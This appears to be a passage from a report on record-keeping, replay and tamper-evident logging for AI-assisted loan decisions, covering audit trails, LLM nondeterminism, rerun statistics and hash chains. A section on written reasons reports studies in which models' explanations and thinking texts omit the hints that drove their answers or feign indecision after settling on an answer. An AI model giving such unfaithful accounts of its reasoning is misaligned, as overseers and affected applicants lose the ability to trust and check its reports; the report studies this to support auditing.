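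Randomness can let a decision-maker rerun a system until it gives the desired result. In the earlier example, the language model had a 55% chance of recommending refusal at a temperature of 1. A lender that wanted to refuse the courier could run the file up to three times and keep the first refusal, which it would get about 91% of the time. The recorded refusal would still be a genuine output of the system. Kroll and colleagues suggest deriving all the random choices from one recorded seed that the decision-maker cannot pick alone. For example, applicants could contribute a number on the application form.

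Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to the US lottery that awards 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw and get the same winners. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors led the State Department to announce wrong results. Under their redesign, the department would commit to its software well before the draw, commit to the applications, take its random seed from an outside source, and prove that the software and applications produced the announced result. They concede that it is harder to prove that the applications came from real people, since an operator could add invented ones.

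The courier's lender has a similar problem, because a commitment preserves a bank statement whether or not it is correct. Kroll and colleagues stress that a rule can be applied consistently and still be a bad rule. Michigan's MiDAS, for example, could have passed a test of procedural regularity while accusing thousands of innocent people.

Language models make the 2017 proposal harder to apply. The proof requires a calculation that others can reproduce exactly, which may not be possible on the provider's servers. The lender also can't commit to the decision rule, because the provider holds the model's weights. Kroll and colleagues admit that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one popular family of these proofs requires a prohibitive amount of computation for training a model. Proving a single decision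 takes much less, so this doesn't rule out a proof for the van loan. However, a proof about the software would not cover the loan officer's decision to confirm the refusal.

### What happened before anyone applied

Somebody at the lender chose 640 as the threshold, somebody else decided which past borrowers to train the scoring model on, and a manager signed the contract for the language model. If the courier's real complaint is that the system handles irregular income badly, choices like these probably explain the problem, and a proof of consistency does not cover them.

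*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an internal audit team build up a "transparency trail" while an AI product is still in development. The idea comes from the design history file that US law requires makers of many medical devices to keep, which documents what the design had to achieve, how the maker reviewed and tested it, and what changed. The audit team starts with the product's purpose and likely harms, then lists everyone who worked on it and what they contributed, so that a later investigator knows whom to ask. It also interviews the engineers, because choices that each look sensible to one team can fail in combination. After these steps, it collects the documents and tests the system.

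One of their invented clients wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Filling in a standard description of the training photographs showed that men and women were fairly evenly represented, but nearly 78% of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or under. Someone with only the booth's logs would need to see many failures among older customers before suspecting the age imbalance. The equivalent for the lender would be a count of self-employed borrowers in the scoring model's training data.

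An internal audit team can see training data and early versions of a model, which companies often withhold from outsiders as trade secrets. But its members are employees and report mainly to colleagues. Raji and colleagues also found that documents can be scattered or missing, so the auditors may have someone write them up afterwards or write them themselves. A reason written down a year after a choice is weaker evidence than a note made that day. Because the audit ends before launch, it also does not record what happened to the courier.

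*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extends the record to the decision and its aftermath. Its approach comes from English administrative law, under which a court reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the process was proper. For example, the court asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether they handed the decision over entirely to someone else. A court can often answer such questions from records of what went into a decision, without understanding how a model works inside. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this way of examining a decision also suits private lenders, though they don't argue that lenders must meet the standards of public law.

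Their framework starts with commissioning, which covers the reasons for buying or building the system, the assessment of its likely effects and the contracts with suppliers. It also covers how people made the decisions before the system was introduced, which the court later ordered UnitedHealth to disclose. For model building, they want records of the options developers rejected as well as those they chose. They also want records of later audits and disclosures, including who received what, when and on what legal basis.

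Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because staff don't think to record something. They also insist on recording how people actually use a system, since daily practice drifts from the manual. If the lender's manual requires officers to read the whole file, but this officer saw only a score and a one-line summary, producing the manual in court would be misleading.

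They decline to give a fixed list of records. They say an organisation should work out who is likely to ask, then keep records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to those people. This is sensible, but it leaves the lender to judge what is proportionate, even though a full record might embarrass the lender.

Kroll returned to the subject alone in *Outlining Traceability* (2021), arguing that records must show how and why people created a system as well as how it worked. Kroll also compared what policy documents around the world require with the tools engineers have, and found gaps. Other researchers have focused on how data moves. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes their idea, decision provenance, as tracing data across the boundaries between systems and organisations instead of inspecting the model alone. If a credit bureau had merged the courier's history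 with a stranger's, the score of 612 would be wrong even if the scoring model worked perfectly. According to the same paper, this literature sets out what people should be able to trace but has not mapped where tracing fails in a large working recommender system.

A complete trail can also lead to a poor reason. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a technical definition of traceability as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". The paper objects that a trace contains no assessment of whether each element does so. The lender might trace the 640 threshold to the minutes of a committee meeting, and the minutes might record only that other lenders use 640.

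### Approvals and waivers as events

Ojewale and colleagues, whose hypothetical mortgage assistant appeared earlier, make the most detailed proposal for language models. They want the company that trains a model to log where its data came from, how it filtered the data, which settings it used, and which test results it relied on when deciding to release the model. An organisation that adopts the model would log the exact version, the restrictions on its use and the person responsible. If it trains the model further, or just writes a prompt and connects a search index, it would also log each new version of each part, the tests and the decision to go live. After that, it would log which version served which customers, when anything changed, and what staff did about each incident.

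Engineering tools already capture some of this. Ojewale and colleagues add human decisions to the same log as three types of event. An approval authorises a change, such as a new dataset or a wider rollout. A waiver permits a departure from the normal controls, within limits of time or scope. An attestation is someone's formal statement that a fact is true, for example that testing is complete. Each event records the person responsible, their reasons and references to supporting documents.

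Suppose that in September 2025 the lender's risk committee let the language model go live for self-employed applicants before anyone had finished testing it on irregular incomes, on condition that the tests be done by December. A waiver would record this, and it might help the courier more than any technical log. The courier's lawyer could also use it as evidence against the lender. The proposal makes a waiver easy to record, but it can't make committee members want to record one. They will know the legal risk, so they may write something bland or settle the matter in conversation and leave no record.

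The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing software send an event whenever someone trains, tests, deploys or uses a model, and a form collects human decisions. The storage layer adds each event to the end of a log and links it to the one before, so that later tampering can be detected. The use layer lets an auditor check the log, pull out everything about one deployment in date order, compare two versions and export the evidence. Exports can also be logged as events, which shows who has looked at what.

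Every event records an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and the model, dataset and deployment concerned. An industry can add its own requirements, such as an approval before any deployment. Shared identifiers matter because if a provider's log and a lender's log use different names for the same model version, somebody has to match them by hand months later.

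Companies that won't share their logs can exchange signed pointers. The provider would give the lender the location and number of a log entry, a few harmless details such as the model version, and a hash of the underlying file. An auditor who later obtained the file could use the hash to confirm that it was the right one. Until then, the pointer shows little more than that the provider has recorded something.

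Ojewale and colleagues admit that their audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. If refusals of self-employed applicants rose the week after an engineer changed the prompt, the log would give the lender reason to suspect the change, but the lender would still have to test it. They also expect busy systems to generate millions of records, and they ask who should control access to them. Their working software implements only part of the design and leaves out confidentiality. They leave for future work whether auditors can use it and whether its presence changes how people behave.

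### What agents add

The courier's lender used a fixed sequence of score, search and recommendation. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so a record of only the inputs and the final answer can miss most of what happened. If a newer version of the lender's system could request documents, query the credit bureau and assign cases to underwriters, its record would need to include the exact request and reply for every call to other software. If the agent queried the bureau about the wrong address, the request would show the mistake, while the reply alone might look like a clean report on a person with no credit history.

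The record should also include plans that the agent considered and dropped. If it began to refer the courier to an underwriter and then decided against it, a reviewer would want to know what it had read in between. The model itself writes the notes on these plans, and they may not describe its actual reasoning.

Agents also hand work to other agents, sometimes at other companies. The lender's agent might ask a document-checking firm's agent to verify the parcel contract, and that agent might start a third one that exists for only a few seconds. Each entry then has to identify the agent that acted, the person or organisation it acted for and the authority it had. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, already signs its web requests cryptographically so that the receiving site can verify where they came from, but the signature doesn't show that the courier's lender authorised the request. Someone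 also has to join the separate logs into one sequence, most naturally whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. For the van loan that would be the lender, which would need its suppliers' agreement before the first application because it will have little leverage after a complaint.

### A record for the van loan

One record for the courier's refusal can combine these proposals. The easiest way to choose its fields is to start from the questions somebody might ask in December 2026.

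| Field | What the lender stores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and times | When the application arrived, the model answered and the officer confirmed | Which rules and versions were in force, and what happened first? |
| Facts received | The application form and the credit bureau's file, as they arrived | Were the facts about the courier right? |
| Score | The 612, the inputs to it, the scoring model's version and the 640 threshold | Did the lender calculate the score correctly, and why was there no automatic approval? |
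| Retrieved documents | The search terms and the full text of the pages found | What did the language model have to go on, and what did the search miss? |
| Prompt | The complete instructions and their version number | Did the lender tell the model to do anything improper? |
| Model and settings | The provider, exact model version, temperature and request number | Can anyone rerun the case, and which of the provider's logs are relevant? |
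| All outputs | Every response in full, including failed and repeated attempts | Did the lender keep the first answer or the one it preferred? |
| Extracted decision | The label "refuse" and how the software arrived at it | Did the model recommend refusal, or did the software fill it in? |
| Human review | What the officer's screen showed, what the officer opened, and the officer's own reason | Did a person weigh the parcel contract? |
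| Notice | The letter to the courier | Do the reasons in the letter match the ones on file? |
| Links to shared records | Approvals, waivers, test results and supplier contracts | Who judged this system fit for self-employed applicants, and on what evidence? |
| Later events | The complaint, any legal hold, and everyone who opened or copied the file | Has anyone changed the file, and who has seen it? |

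The courier mostly needs the facts, the documents, the human review and the letter. A regulator comparing thousands of refusals would start with the scores, the extracted decisions and the shared records. The lender could fill in nearly every row by copying information that already passes through its systems. The exception is the officer's own reason, which somebody has to ask for when the decision is made, and which is also the field most likely to contain a stock phrase.

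The table doesn't sort the fields by legal duty, and an entry may serve several duties or none. It also covers only the courier, so a comparison with approved applicants would require the same fields for them.

### Cost, privacy, secrecy and unread records

Storage is a lender's smallest cost in keeping decision records. Suppose each case takes five megabytes, most of it scanned bank statements, and the lender handles 100,000 applications a year. That comes to 500 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The prompt and the approvals are the same for thousands of cases, so the lender can store them once and link to them. Developing a model takes far more space. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails*, a reference page on the technique, mentions terabytes of logs, test results and old datasets for a comprehensive project.

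Staff time is probably the larger expense. The Institute warns that connecting a trail to all of a company's development tools may require custom software, and that the discipline required can slow the work down. Raji and colleagues accept this, calling the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Ojewale and colleagues describe the burden of their own software as modest, but neither they nor the Institute give measurements. There is good reason to think a loan record is affordable, but much less evidence that a trail would be for a company that retrains its models every week.

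Privacy is harder to deal with, because the fields that help the courier most are also the most revealing. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could interest police or surveillance programmes, and that a leak would do most harm to people who are already vulnerable. Ojewale and colleagues prefer to keep raw text out of the main log, so their software can store a hash of each request and response there and point to a fuller log with stricter access controls. This protects applicants while both logs exist. If the lender deletes the fuller log after a year, anyone holding a surviving copy can use the hash to confirm that it is genuine, but nobody can recover a bank statement from the hash. Even a statement reissued by the bank would probably fail the check, because a new print date would change the hash.

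The officer has privacy interests too. A log of which pages the officer opened, and for how long, would show whether the review was real. But a manager could use the same log to rank officers by speed, and officers who knew about it might leave files open to look diligent. Ojewale and colleagues say that the existence of logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, but the lender can't examine the quality of human review without some record of it.

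The objection from trade secrets is about disclosure. Kroll and colleagues accept that a lender may have good reasons to hide its credit formula, partly because applicants who knew it could adjust whatever it measures without becoming any more likely to repay. The lender can still keep a full record and show it to a court under a confidentiality order. Secrecy is a bigger problem when a supplier holds the material. Much as in Houston, an Australian mentioned by Cobbe and colleagues could not find out how a system had calculated a rent subsidy because the system was a third party's intellectual property. They recommend arrangements that let a customer audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information. A small lender may not be able to get such terms from a large AI company, in which case it should at least store everything it sends to the model and everything it gets back.

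Finally, a lender may keep all of these records and never look at them. Cobbe and colleagues note that too many records can hide a problem as effectively as too few, whether or not anyone intends it, and the Institute adds that interpreting complex logs takes time and expertise. Better search tools would help, but they can't recover information that was never recorded. The lender could check for missing information by picking ten refusals at random each month and asking someone who did not build the system to answer the questions in the table from the records alone. If that person can't find out what the officer saw, the lender can still ask the officer.

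## Experiments on replaying decisions made by language models

A lender with a complete record of the van loan could try to rerun the case. A run at a temperature of zero should be the easiest to repeat because it involves no random draw, but the same prompt can produce different text, mainly because of rounding.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Horace He explains the consequences in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company posted in September 2025. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Each addition can lose digits, so the order of the additions affects the total:

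(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first sum, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros). In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The post also reports a test in which eight numbers that should add up to zero were added in 10,000 random orders, producing 102 different totals.

To score one token, a language model adds up many long columns of numbers, and graphics processors (GPUs) divide this work among many small cores. A GPU that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The post shows that the variation is therefore mostly not due to cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a popular explanation.

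The order changes because the load on the server changes. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, which is much cheaper than processing them one at a time. A large batch has enough work for each core to do whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add up the subtotals. The courier's file might go through in a large batch on a busy afternoon and in a small one at night, and the GPU could add the same numbers in a different order each time. Software has batch invariance if the size of the batch doesn't affect the result for any one request, but most commercial services lack this property.

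Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model with published weights. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers, and the most common one occurred 78 times. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

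The first difference was harmless, since Queens is in New York City, but the lab did not measure how many of the 80 answers differed in substance. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a decision by giving a model 188 requests that each required it to call another piece of software, and varying the other requests in the batch. The model made a different call in two cases, about 1%.

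Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the runs in three number formats: BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps few significant digits; FP16, which keeps a few more; and FP32, which uses 32 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, was the least stable model. In BF16, its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, and the length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. FP16 reduced these figures to about 6 points and 6,000 tokens, and FP32 reduced both to zero, although small differences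 remained on other tests.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning, varied by only about 2 points and 119 tokens on the same problems in BF16. Part of the difference in length comes from the set-up, which allowed the reasoning models sixteen times as many tokens. Still, rounding has more chances to change a token in a longer answer, so switching to a reasoning model may make a lender's decisions harder to replay.

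Rounding changes a token only if another candidate is nearly as probable. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times alongside varying numbers of other prompts and recorded the token probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied at all. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities, because a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability p by roughly p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 2.5 percentage points, while one of 0.99 moves by about 0.1. The results were similar for models from four companies and for four kinds of chip.

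In the courier's case, "refuse" had a score of 2.0 and "refer" had 1.6. Qi and colleagues describe a run in which one score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to reverse the order of two tokens. A shift of 0.125 would not close the courier's gap of 0.4, so the model would probably still choose "refuse" at temperature zero. But if the model wrote its reasons first, a change to one word in them could change the scores for "refuse" and "refer".

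Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to show how fragile an output is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) offers some support. A model estimated five times whether each answer in one set met a marking criterion. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and in all of those cases the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. If the provider's interface returns token probabilities, the lender could store those for "refuse" and "refer" at almost no cost, so that anyone reading the file later would know how close the decision had been.

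A server's answers to the same request can vary even when it handles one request at a time. Many servers keep their calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way (prefix caching). The lender's standing instructions are the same for every applicant, so a server could reuse its calculations for them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 multi-step tasks at temperature zero. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. With reuse, one model took a different course than before in 37% of the tasks, and a compressed version of it did so in 83%. When the cache was restored to its earlier state, the results repeated exactly. The answer therefore depended on what the server had stored from earlier requests, which a customer of a hosted service normally can't see or record.

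### What exact replay costs

In its speed test, Thinking Machines Lab produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved version. Other groups have since looked for faster ways to keep the additions in a fixed order. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, offers a deterministic mode based on the lab's method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports 50 trials in which one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

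SGLang's mode slows every request in a batch, including those nobody will need to replay. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking only the requests a customer marks. The server generates a group of tokens in the ordinary way. The same model then recalculates them in a group of fixed size, so the additions always follow the same order. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If one differs, the server keeps the tokens before it, substitutes the recalculated token and continues from there. In one test, more than half of the requests needed no correction.

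*CoRun* (2026) describes a simpler method that pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. For each of three models, all 32 test prompts gave identical results alone and in a batch. The outputs were at most eight tokens long, so this is weak evidence about long reasoning. BlockLock reserves a fixed amount of space in the batch for a protected request, so that the other requests can change without affecting it.

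| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | On average 34% slower in LMSYS's tests, and 24–36% less output per second in those of Gond and colleagues |
| LLM-42 | About 2% less output per second with one protected request among eleven; SGLang's mode lost more than half in the same test |
| CoRun | 3.1 to 3.3 times the processing time of ordinary batching, in an imitation built by Qi and colleagues |
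| BlockLock | 0.5–0.8% more processing time than ordinary batching |

These figures come from different hardware and workloads, and CoRun's comes from the developers of a rival method. BlockLock's guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. But the general trend is clear enough. In 2025 a provider had to accept a large slowdown to make outputs repeatable, and by late 2026 it could do so for a small share of its requests with a slowdown of a few per cent.

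A deterministic mode has to be on when the original decision is made. Suppose the lender's server ran in normal mode in October 2025, and somebody switched on a deterministic mode later to investigate the complaint. The reruns would all match each other, but they might not match the original decision, because the server did the additions in a different order when it made that decision.

A more basic problem for the courier's lender is that it rents its model and cannot choose how the server works. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services do not currently guarantee determinism, and quotes Anthropic's warning that even at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

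A lender that runs a model itself has better prospects. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that earlier runs were reproduced token for token in all 80 tasks on another machine with the same type of GPU, a newer driver and the same version of the serving software. The tests processed one request at a time and controlled the cache. Exact replay of a language model is therefore possible on other hardware of the same type, but a lender would need to keep the weights and the software, and have a suitable GPU when the complaint arrives.

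### The case for letting answers vary

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that identical output, or bitwise determinism, is the wrong goal, because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers and one fixed answer conceals them. The paper would give priority to distributional reproducibility, where answers recur at the same rates, and semantic stability, where the meaning or outcome stays the same even if the words change. In its experiments, tests that took one fixed answer per prompt underestimated the risk of rare, dangerous outputs that repeated sampling revealed.

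The model's decision in the courier's case was close. At a temperature of 1, its scores would give "refer" a 37% chance. At temperature zero, the model would recommend refusal nearly every time from the same scores, and the lender might mistake that consistency for a sign that the case was clear.

However, this objection applies more to temperature zero than to batch invariance. According to LMSYS, SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request, so the same input and seed give the same output at any temperature. A lender could run the file with 200 different seeds to see how the recommendations vary, and an expert for the courier could repeat all 200 runs on a matching server. Joshi and colleagues are right that a single output shows little about how a model treats a case, but repeatable software makes it easier to check someone else's measurement of the variation.

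### Retired models, changed documents and live tools

None of these methods can bring back a model that the provider has retired. The lender could rerun the case on the model's successor, and Han tested how well that works. Han gave 32 invented financial cases, three times each, to four dated releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The usual answers from the first two releases matched in every case. After that, agreement with the first release fell to 29 of 32 cases (0.906). Every changed answer was more cautious, for example "hold" instead of "buy". If that pattern extended to loans, a newer model would be more likely than the old one to refuse the courier, so the rerun would make the lender's decision look better supported than it was.

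The third and fourth releases also disagreed with the first on different cases. A lender that rechecked its files after one upgrade would have to do it again after the next.

Access to the old version helps a great deal but doesn't remove all the variation. Han ran a fixed version of Claude Haiku through Anthropic's service 320 times at temperature zero, and one run gave a different answer from the usual one for its case. In one of 960 runs, Claude Opus 5 referred a credit application that was a clear approval, citing a single delinquency in the applicant's history. A small model on a local machine gave the usual answer in all 320 runs at temperature zero. Han presents these results as counterexamples and does not estimate rates from them.

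Other tasks have produced much more disagreement. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort 1,131 research records twice under nominally identical conditions. The two runs disagreed on 94 records (8.3%), even though they kept similar totals of 493 and 509. A lender that monitored only its monthly refusal rate could miss the same problem, because the rate can stay nearly the same even if a second run would refuse some approved applicants and approve some refused ones.

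A replay also has to use the original documents in the prompt. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) match each source of variation with a remedy. A seed can often reproduce the random draws, but it can't keep a web page or database entry from changing. They recommend frozen copies of retrieved documents and, for live tools, either recorded responses or a snapshot of the system the agent consulted.

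Recorded responses would work for the van loan because the lender's software always followed the same steps. But an agent might send the credit bureau a request in the rerun that it did not send the first time, and the record would contain no reply. Khatchadourian therefore wants the replay rules to state what happens to such requests, and wants the tester to undo the agent's changes before each new attempt.

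Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of two synthetic financial tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled faulty data records, it reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. Some models repeated their tool calls more often than their decisions. When GPT-OSS 20B investigated suspicious transactions, it repeated its sequence of tools in 92% of cases and its decision in 86%, so the same sequence of calls did not guarantee the same decision.

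Saving every file may not be enough if nobody can find the right one. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records of AI agents developing trading strategies. When the files were ordered by stage of the work and linked to each other, a language model acting as auditor found all the evidence it was looking for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. With the same files unorganised and the same limit on searches, it found 43% of the evidence and could replay none of the decisions. A human auditor with more time might do better. The replays also reused one model's saved proposal, so they reconstructed that part rather than running the model again.

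### Two hundred runs of the van loan

Suppose the lender still has access to the model and kept the prompt, the documents and the settings, including a temperature of 0.15. With scores of 2.0 for "refuse" and 1.6 for "refer", the model would recommend refusal in about 93.5% of runs. The lender does not know the true rate, so it runs the file 200 times with a new random seed each time and gets 188 refusals (94%) and 12 referrals.

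Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.94, n is the 200 runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 89.8% to 96.5%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

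A simpler textbook formula would give a similar range, 90.7% to 97.3%. But if all 200 runs ended in refusal, that formula would give 100% to 100%, wrongly implying proof that the model always refuses. The Wilson interval would be 98.1% to 100%. With fewer runs, the Wilson interval is wider, at about 76% to 99% for 19 refusals out of 20.

The system recommended refusal in 188 of 200 reruns, so the lender can fairly reject the suggestion that the courier's refusal was a fluke. Under the conditions of the rerun, the system recommends refusal in roughly nine cases out of ten or more. The courier can point out that the system also refers the same file to an underwriter about one time in seventeen. A court might or might not think that matters, but the lender should report the 12 referrals along with the 188 refusals.

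The calculation does not show whether the refusal was lawful, whether the bank statements were correct, or whether the rerun took place under the same conditions as on 1 October 2025. It also leaves out the loan officer, who might have overruled the model.

The interval also assumes that the runs are independent. If the lender used one seed for all 200 runs, or ran them at temperature zero on the same server during a quiet hour, it might repeat a single calculation 200 times. The 200 refusals would then give a narrow interval based on only one result. The lender should spread the runs over busy and quiet periods and record the time of each. At temperatures above zero, it should also vary the seed.

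### Whether the written reasons drove the answer

The record also contains the language model's explanation for the refusal, which might be that the courier's income was too irregular. Even if more than 200 reruns produced this explanation, they would not prove that the irregular income caused the refusal, because the model could produce the same wrong explanation every time.

To test a model's explanations of its answers, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an authority favours a certain answer, and check whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, the hint probably affected the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which hints swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. Other researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether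 the answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the part they removed or altered.

In 2025 Anthropic studied reasoning models. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had driven their answers, even though their long working might be expected to reveal more. They acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. Another study found that reasoning models were considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one type of hint.

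The results from 2026 suggest that it matters which text the lender keeps. Reasoning models produce a thinking text before their final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that models acknowledged the hints in 87.5% of thinking texts but in only 28.6% of answers. The comparison relied on keywords, and a mention of a hint is not necessarily an acknowledgment that it affected the answer. Even so, the lender's paragraph of reasons is part of the answer, so the lender should also store the thinking text if the provider supplies it.

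The thinking text is not a reliable account of the cause either. The same paper cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers examined the models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning as if still undecided. Ren and colleagues similarly report that, in finance, models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match what drove their answers.

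A rerun can test the stated reason more directly. The lender could edit the bank statements so that the courier earned the same amount over the year in equal monthly payments, change nothing else, and run the file another 200 times. If refusals fell from 188 to 40, the irregularity clearly mattered. If they stayed near 188, the explanation would look doubtful, but it could still be partly true. Irregular income and a low balance, for example, might each have been enough to produce a refusal, so removing only one would change nothing. The lender would have to test the file with each one removed separately and then with both removed.

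This is a much better test than asking the model for another explanation, but a lender that expects to defend the stated reason has to run the test before the provider retires the model. Ren and colleagues propose that auditors regularly sample decisions, replay them, and report how often the results match and why they sometimes don't. They measure progress by whether an auditor can do this from the records alone, without relying on the agent's explanation.

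## Tests of tamper-evident logs

Every rerun of the van loan decision starts from the lender's own file. The lender has held that file for fourteen months and is now a party to the dispute. Someone with access to the database could have changed a score of 642 to 612 after the courier complained, and a rerun from the altered file would have supported the refusal. Tamper-evident logs use cryptography to expose such changes.

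### From a hash to a tree

SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any length to a 32-byte code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of a score in the file gives a completely different one. Two different files can in principle share a hash (a collision), but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. A brute-force search would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

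Storing a hash next to each record achieves little, because anyone who edits the record can compute a new hash as well. A hash chain includes the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the courier's refusal is record 500 and the log has reached record 900. Editing record 500 changes its hash and therefore every hash after it. To make the log look consistent, an employee would have to recompute all 401 hashes from 500 to 900. A laptop can do that in moments, so the chain offers little protection unless somebody outside the lender holds a copy of a later hash. If the regulator received the hash of record 900 before the edit, the recomputed one won't match it.

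Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that comparing final hashes is a reliable way to detect changes to a log. If two different logs of the same length had the same final hash, an auditor working backwards from the end would reach a step where different inputs to the hash function gave the same output, which is a collision. Anyone who could alter a log without changing its length or final hash could therefore find a collision.

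Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking hashes in 1991 to stop a time-stamping service from backdating documents. Each certificate depended on earlier ones, so a false date would have conflicted with certificates that customers already held. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a logging machine that protects entries with a secret key, regularly replaces the key with one calculated from it, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds the current key but can't use it to calculate the morning's keys, and so can't rewrite the morning's entries undetected. A lender that kept a copy of the starting key still could.

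A Merkle tree makes checking a single record quicker. With eight records, the software hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. To show that record 3 is in the tree, the lender supplies the record and three hashes: one for record 4, one for records 1–2, and one for records 5–8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, hashing after each step, and compares the final hash with the root.

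In a Merkle tree, each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that a record is included. A log of 1,000,000 records needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. With a plain hash chain, an auditor would need nearly a million steps to connect the first record to the final hash. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach adapted the tree to logs that keep growing. An auditor who kept last month's root can use a similarly short proof to check that this month's log still contains everything last month's did.

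The courier's proof would contain only hashes, not other applicants' files. But *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) points out that a hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. If a record consisted only of a credit score, anyone could hash every possible score and look for the match. The lender can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each record before hashing it.

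### What a chain leaves open

A court that receives the lender's log may want to know four different things about it.

| Property | Question about the van loan | What would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Has anyone changed the refusal since it entered the log? | A hash chain, and a later hash held outside the lender |
| Complete | Does the log contain every decision, including the latest? | An outside copy of the newest hash, and an independent count of decisions |
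| Truthful | Did the events in the record happen as described? | Outside evidence, such as the credit bureau's copy of its file |
| Attributable | Who or what created the record? | A digital signature from a key with a known owner |

The chain helps only to detect alteration. Suppose the lender deletes records 861 to 900, the last 40 in the log. The remaining 860 still pass every check, because each entry refers only to the one before it and nothing in record 860 indicates that 861 ever existed. To detect the deletion, someone outside the lender must have kept the hash of a later record, or at least the number of records, which engineers call an anchor.

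*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares four ways a lender could record its signed hashes with outside parties. It could send them to a partner, submit them to a public log run by someone else, have a time-stamping authority sign and date them, or write them to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy. Only the blockchain works without the parties agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. If both parties already accept the same auditor, a time-stamping authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler, so a regulated lender probably doesn't need a blockchain.

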